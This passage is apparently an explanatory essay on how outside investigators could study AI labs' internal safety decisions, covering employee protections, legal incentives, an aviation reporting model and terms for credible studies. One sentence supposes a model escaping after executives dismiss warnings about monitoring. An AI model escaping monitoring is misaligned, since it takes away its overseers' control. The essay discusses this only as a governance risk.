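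In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Balesni saying that former colleagues "are afraid to speak" and worry about searches of their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his characterisation and said that working with outside assessors remained a core part of its safety work.

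Outsiders can't tell from these statements why OpenAI dismissed the three, and Balesni has an interest in how people see his dismissal. But staff who believe he lost his job for talking to evaluators will be careful around future evaluators, whether or not that was the reason. An investigator at OpenAI would need to ask the company for a written promise that employees can speak to them, and should expect some employees to distrust it.

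### What the law protects

California's Senate Bill 53, as passed in 2025, bars developers of advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting serious dangers. It also bars contracts that prevent such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report.

The protection has limits that matter here:

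- It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product manager or a contractor may fall outside it.
- The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
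- The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or power to deal with the problem. Journalists, academics and outside evaluators aren't on that list.

If Balesni and Korbak are right about why OpenAI dismissed them, this part of the act might not help them, because they had been talking to outside evaluators. Other California laws protect a wider range of workers who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a supervisor.

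Whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the law, but most unstated assumptions don't involve one. For example, a tester might tell a researcher that a manager ignores concerns raised without figures, including one about a fault that damages a few customers' files. The tester is describing a lawful decision, so researchers who study ordinary judgement like this need the lab to agree to protect participants.

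### The dilemma of candour

Even a well-protected employee may hesitate if the investigator's findings could end up in court. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's culture puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. A study that found such a culture would be valuable to the state's lawyers, and OpenAI's lawyers would know that when deciding whether to agree to one.

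Managers can learn the same lesson about their own records. A manager who has watched lawyers read out colleagues' emails may write "approved after discussion" instead of "without the competitor, I would wait". They may also copy in a lawyer, hoping to make the conversation legally privileged. At Anthropic, METR would not be able to see the conversation if it really was privileged. Lawsuits give labs an obvious incentive to write less down, though it would be hard to measure whether they do so for that reason.

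Keeping everything confidential creates a different problem. Suppose an investigator discovers that executives routinely dismiss warnings about monitoring, but has promised to tell only those executives. They can ignore the finding, and if a model later escapes, only they and the investigator will know they had received it.

OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is a partial compromise, because a board committee sees what the public can't. The committee could act on a finding without publicly naming anyone. But it is part of the organisation under study, so it can't fully replace outside accountability.

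### Could labs copy aviation's reporting system?

In 1974, an airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake and told their company, but the warning never reached other airlines. The regulator, the FAA, wanted to hear about such near misses, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has collected the reports instead since 1976.

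A pilot who may have broken a rule can send NASA a report of what happened. NASA removes identifying details before adding the report to a database. The FAA's own rules bar it from using the report to punish the pilot, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

If the FAA learns about the violation from somebody else, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record. But it will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot meets a few other conditions, such as having no violation in the previous five years. Pilots give up some privacy in exchange for this protection, and the FAA gets information it would otherwise never receive.

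This system would work quite well for honest mistakes at a lab, such as an engineer accidentally running the tests on last week's version, because staff could report them without fear. It is poorly suited to safety trade-offs because the waiver excludes deliberate acts, and the Thursday manager shipped the update on purpose. A lab would need to also protect judgements made in good faith and within policy, while excluding concealment and knowing breaches.

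Another difference is that a pilot mainly fears the regulator, while a lab manager fears their employer. The regulator can promise not to punish, and the employer can make a similar promise about discipline, as airlines do when observers ride in the cockpit. But neither the lab nor a reporting body can stop an injured customer from suing. Only a change in the law could keep the reports out of such a lawsuit, and legislators might reasonably refuse if the change also hid evidence from the victims.

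Anonymity would also be harder to protect than in aviation. Thousands of pilots could have written a report about a missed altitude, so removing the name is enough to hide the author. But if a lab has four launch managers and only one approved an update the day after a rival's launch, removing the manager's name wouldn't hide who it was. A body that collected reports from several labs and published them a year later could hide people better, but competing labs would have to trust it with their secrets.

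Finally, people can report only what they notice. The manager wouldn't file a report saying "I discount worries without figures". But a tester could report that nobody had time to measure the fault, and after 20 such reports an analyst might see the pattern.

### Should outsiders stay out of private reasoning?

There is a serious case for judging labs by their models and conduct rather than by their internal discussions. The reasons for a launch decision often involve unreleased products, training methods and a rival's progress. A source told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, so an investigator can't always avoid trade secrets.

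An archive of frank interviews would also be worth stealing. DT Next reports that one of the Hacktron researchers who broke into OpenAI's systems said the attack could have given him full access to the company's Slack messages. Each additional person with access to the archive gives attackers another account to target.

Staff also need to be able to say foolish things before they make a decision. A tester may raise a half-formed fear only because no outsider will quote it. If staff move these conversations to private calls because observers are present, the lab could make worse decisions and the investigator would learn less.

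Secrecy and security are good reasons to restrict what investigators take away. Investigators can read messages on the lab's own machines, leave out technical details, and accept redactions in agreed categories. They rarely need to know a model's architecture to find out why a manager trusted three days of monitoring.

The risk to open debate is a good reason not to publish named remarks from ongoing discussions, but it is a weaker objection to studying decisions that are some months old, with participants' consent and without their names. Judging labs only by results is also risky, because a mistaken assumption may cause no visible harm until it causes a great deal, and outsiders would then learn about it too late to help.

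### Minimum terms for a credible study

More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published six days after the pledges. Under its conditions, evaluators would keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the lab, and take no payment that depends on their findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture already run a joint business group, so their arrangement would have difficulty meeting the condition on other business. METR has separately proposed private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about limits on access.

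A study of how people decide would need these protections and some additional ones:

- The investigator chooses decisions at random from a complete list that includes releases the lab delayed or cancelled. Suppose staff had raised serious objections to eight of 40 releases. Managers who chose ten for the study could avoid all eight, whereas a random ten would include at least one about 92% of the time.
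- The investigator can invite anyone to a private interview, and managers don't learn who accepted. The lab confirms in writing that its confidentiality terms allow these conversations and that it won't punish anyone for taking part.
- For each decision in the sample, the investigator can read the messages and drafts that people wrote at the time.
- The investigator keeps the interview notes outside the lab and publishes nothing that would identify a participant without their consent. Participants should hear before they start that a court might order the investigator to hand over the notes.
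- The lab has a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to request redactions in categories agreed beforehand. It has no veto, and the report states what the investigator asked to see and didn't get.
- Everyone knows in advance which discoveries the investigator will not keep confidential, such as an immediate danger to the public, and who will hear about them.

A lab that finds this too much could begin with ten old decisions and one outside investigator. It should still accept the terms on sampling and publication, because otherwise readers couldn't tell whether a reassuring result had been cherry-picked.
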